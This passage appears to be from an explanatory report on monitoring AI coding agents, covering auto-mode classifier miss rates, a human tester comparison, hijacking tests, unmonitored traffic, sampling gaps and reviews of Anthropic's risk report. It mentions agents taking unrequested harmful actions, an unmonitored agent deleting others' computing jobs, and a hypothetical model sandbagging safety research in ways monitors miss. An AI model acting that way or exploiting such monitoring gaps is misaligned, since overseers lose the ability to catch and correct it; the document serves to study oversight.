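Later improvements gave the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The agent can't simply make up these facts, as it can its explanations. Apollo Research tested the change by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% and that the improvement held on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

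### Auto mode compared with people

By August 2026, when Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default on most of its plans, users were approving 97% of requests. To find out how carefully users read these requests, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know the study's purpose.

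| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode caught 89%. The testers also showed alarm fatigue, with their catch rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Adding the testers to auto mode would have caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. If the testers' errors had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too, much as different language models tend to fail on the same items.

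The comparison probably overstates auto mode's advantage somewhat. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer protecting a real database. The study also doesn't measure how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked. But these limits are unlikely to reverse a difference as large as that between catch rates of 89% and 13.6%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The figures cover only flagged sessions, and a model graded the harm.

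An outside test, described in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, found far more errors. It used 128 scenarios that varied how risky an action was and how much it could affect. Auto mode blocked 27 of 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, a miss rate of 81%. It also blocked 22 of 111 acceptable actions (about 20%). Some of the missed actions never reached the classifier because the system treats them as safe. Among the unauthorised actions that should have reached it, the miss rate was 70%.

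This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, since the two tests used different actions and defined dangerous actions differently. Both figures depend on the test as well as the monitor. An operator whose users give vague instructions about shared systems should expect more misses than Anthropic found in its own sessions.

Attack tests on a whole product may not show how much its monitor contributes. Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI systems, made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. But without auto mode the average success rate was only 0.09%, less than one success in 720 attempts, so the monitor had almost no room to lower it. The same test is more informative about a similar monitor in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, where automatic review cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.0% to 5.8%. Anthropic commissioned the test,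 and OpenAI has since released a new version of its review.

### Traffic that no monitor reads

A monitor detects nothing in traffic that never reaches it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the largest known example. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both blocking and the recording of flags.

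The error rates in the published tests did not help here. A monitor that records nothing looks the same as one that finds nothing, unless the operator knows roughly how many flags to expect. At the 0.05% rate of the final Constitutional Classifiers, 133 million exchanges would produce about 66,000 flags, so a count of zero should have stood out. A simple precaution is to send harmful test examples through every route users can take and check that the flags arrive.

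Sampling creates a similar gap. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes how the company monitors its staff's use of AI agents. Some monitors review records afterwards, while other controls block actions as they happen. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that incidents occurred in a part of this use where monitors read only 0.2% of records, and that an agent with no monitor deleted other people's computing jobs. At a 0.2% sampling rate, even a perfect monitor would detect only about one incident in 500. If the same problem happened 100 times, the chance of detecting it at least once would be about 18%.

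Reading a record is also only one step towards catching a problem. Taking each share among the cases that got through the previous step,

$$\text{overall recall} = \text{share read} \times \text{share flagged} \times \text{share kept by later filters} \times \text{share recognised by reviewers}$$

The company catches only about 32% of problems if monitors read half of all records and flag 90% of the bad ones they read, later filters keep 80% of those, and human reviewers recognise 90% of the ones that reach them. A report that gave only the monitors' 90% detection rate would be accurate but very misleading.

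*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, makes this criticism of Anthropic and OpenAI, the only two companies GovAI knows to have published anything about such monitoring. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those flags reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every record that employees had independently flagged, but this means little if employees notice only obvious cases. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of outputs they monitor and the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review.

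Anthropic has since expanded its monitoring to cover most other internal use of its frontier agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It also searched old records after models undergoing tests had reached the open internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a first pass selected 9.2 million of the 481 million records (1.9%) for closer review. People would have needed about 153,000 hours to read these at one minute each, so Anthropic used its own models. Nearly all of the 9.2 million must have been false alarms, but because the second stage was automated, they used only compute.

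### Misbehaviour that monitors can read and still miss

The evaluation organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers tentatively agreed that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of monitoring or other safeguards. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

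The review was fairly light because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A critical verdict under those conditions is probably more credible than a favourable one would have been.

Deliberately poor work would be especially hard for monitors to catch. Suppose a model tries less hard on safety research than on other research and doesn't say so. It might complete 20% of the tasks an operator presents as safety research, and 30% of similar tasks presented as improving AI capabilities.

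A monitor that reads one record at a time would struggle to notice this, because a model that fails at a difficult task looks much the same whether or not it tried, and a short or empty chain of thought offers few clues. To see the ten-point gap, someone would have to run similar tasks under both descriptions and compare the results. Three separate monitors reading the same record would have the same difficulty, unless the model's written reasoning showed that it had not tried.
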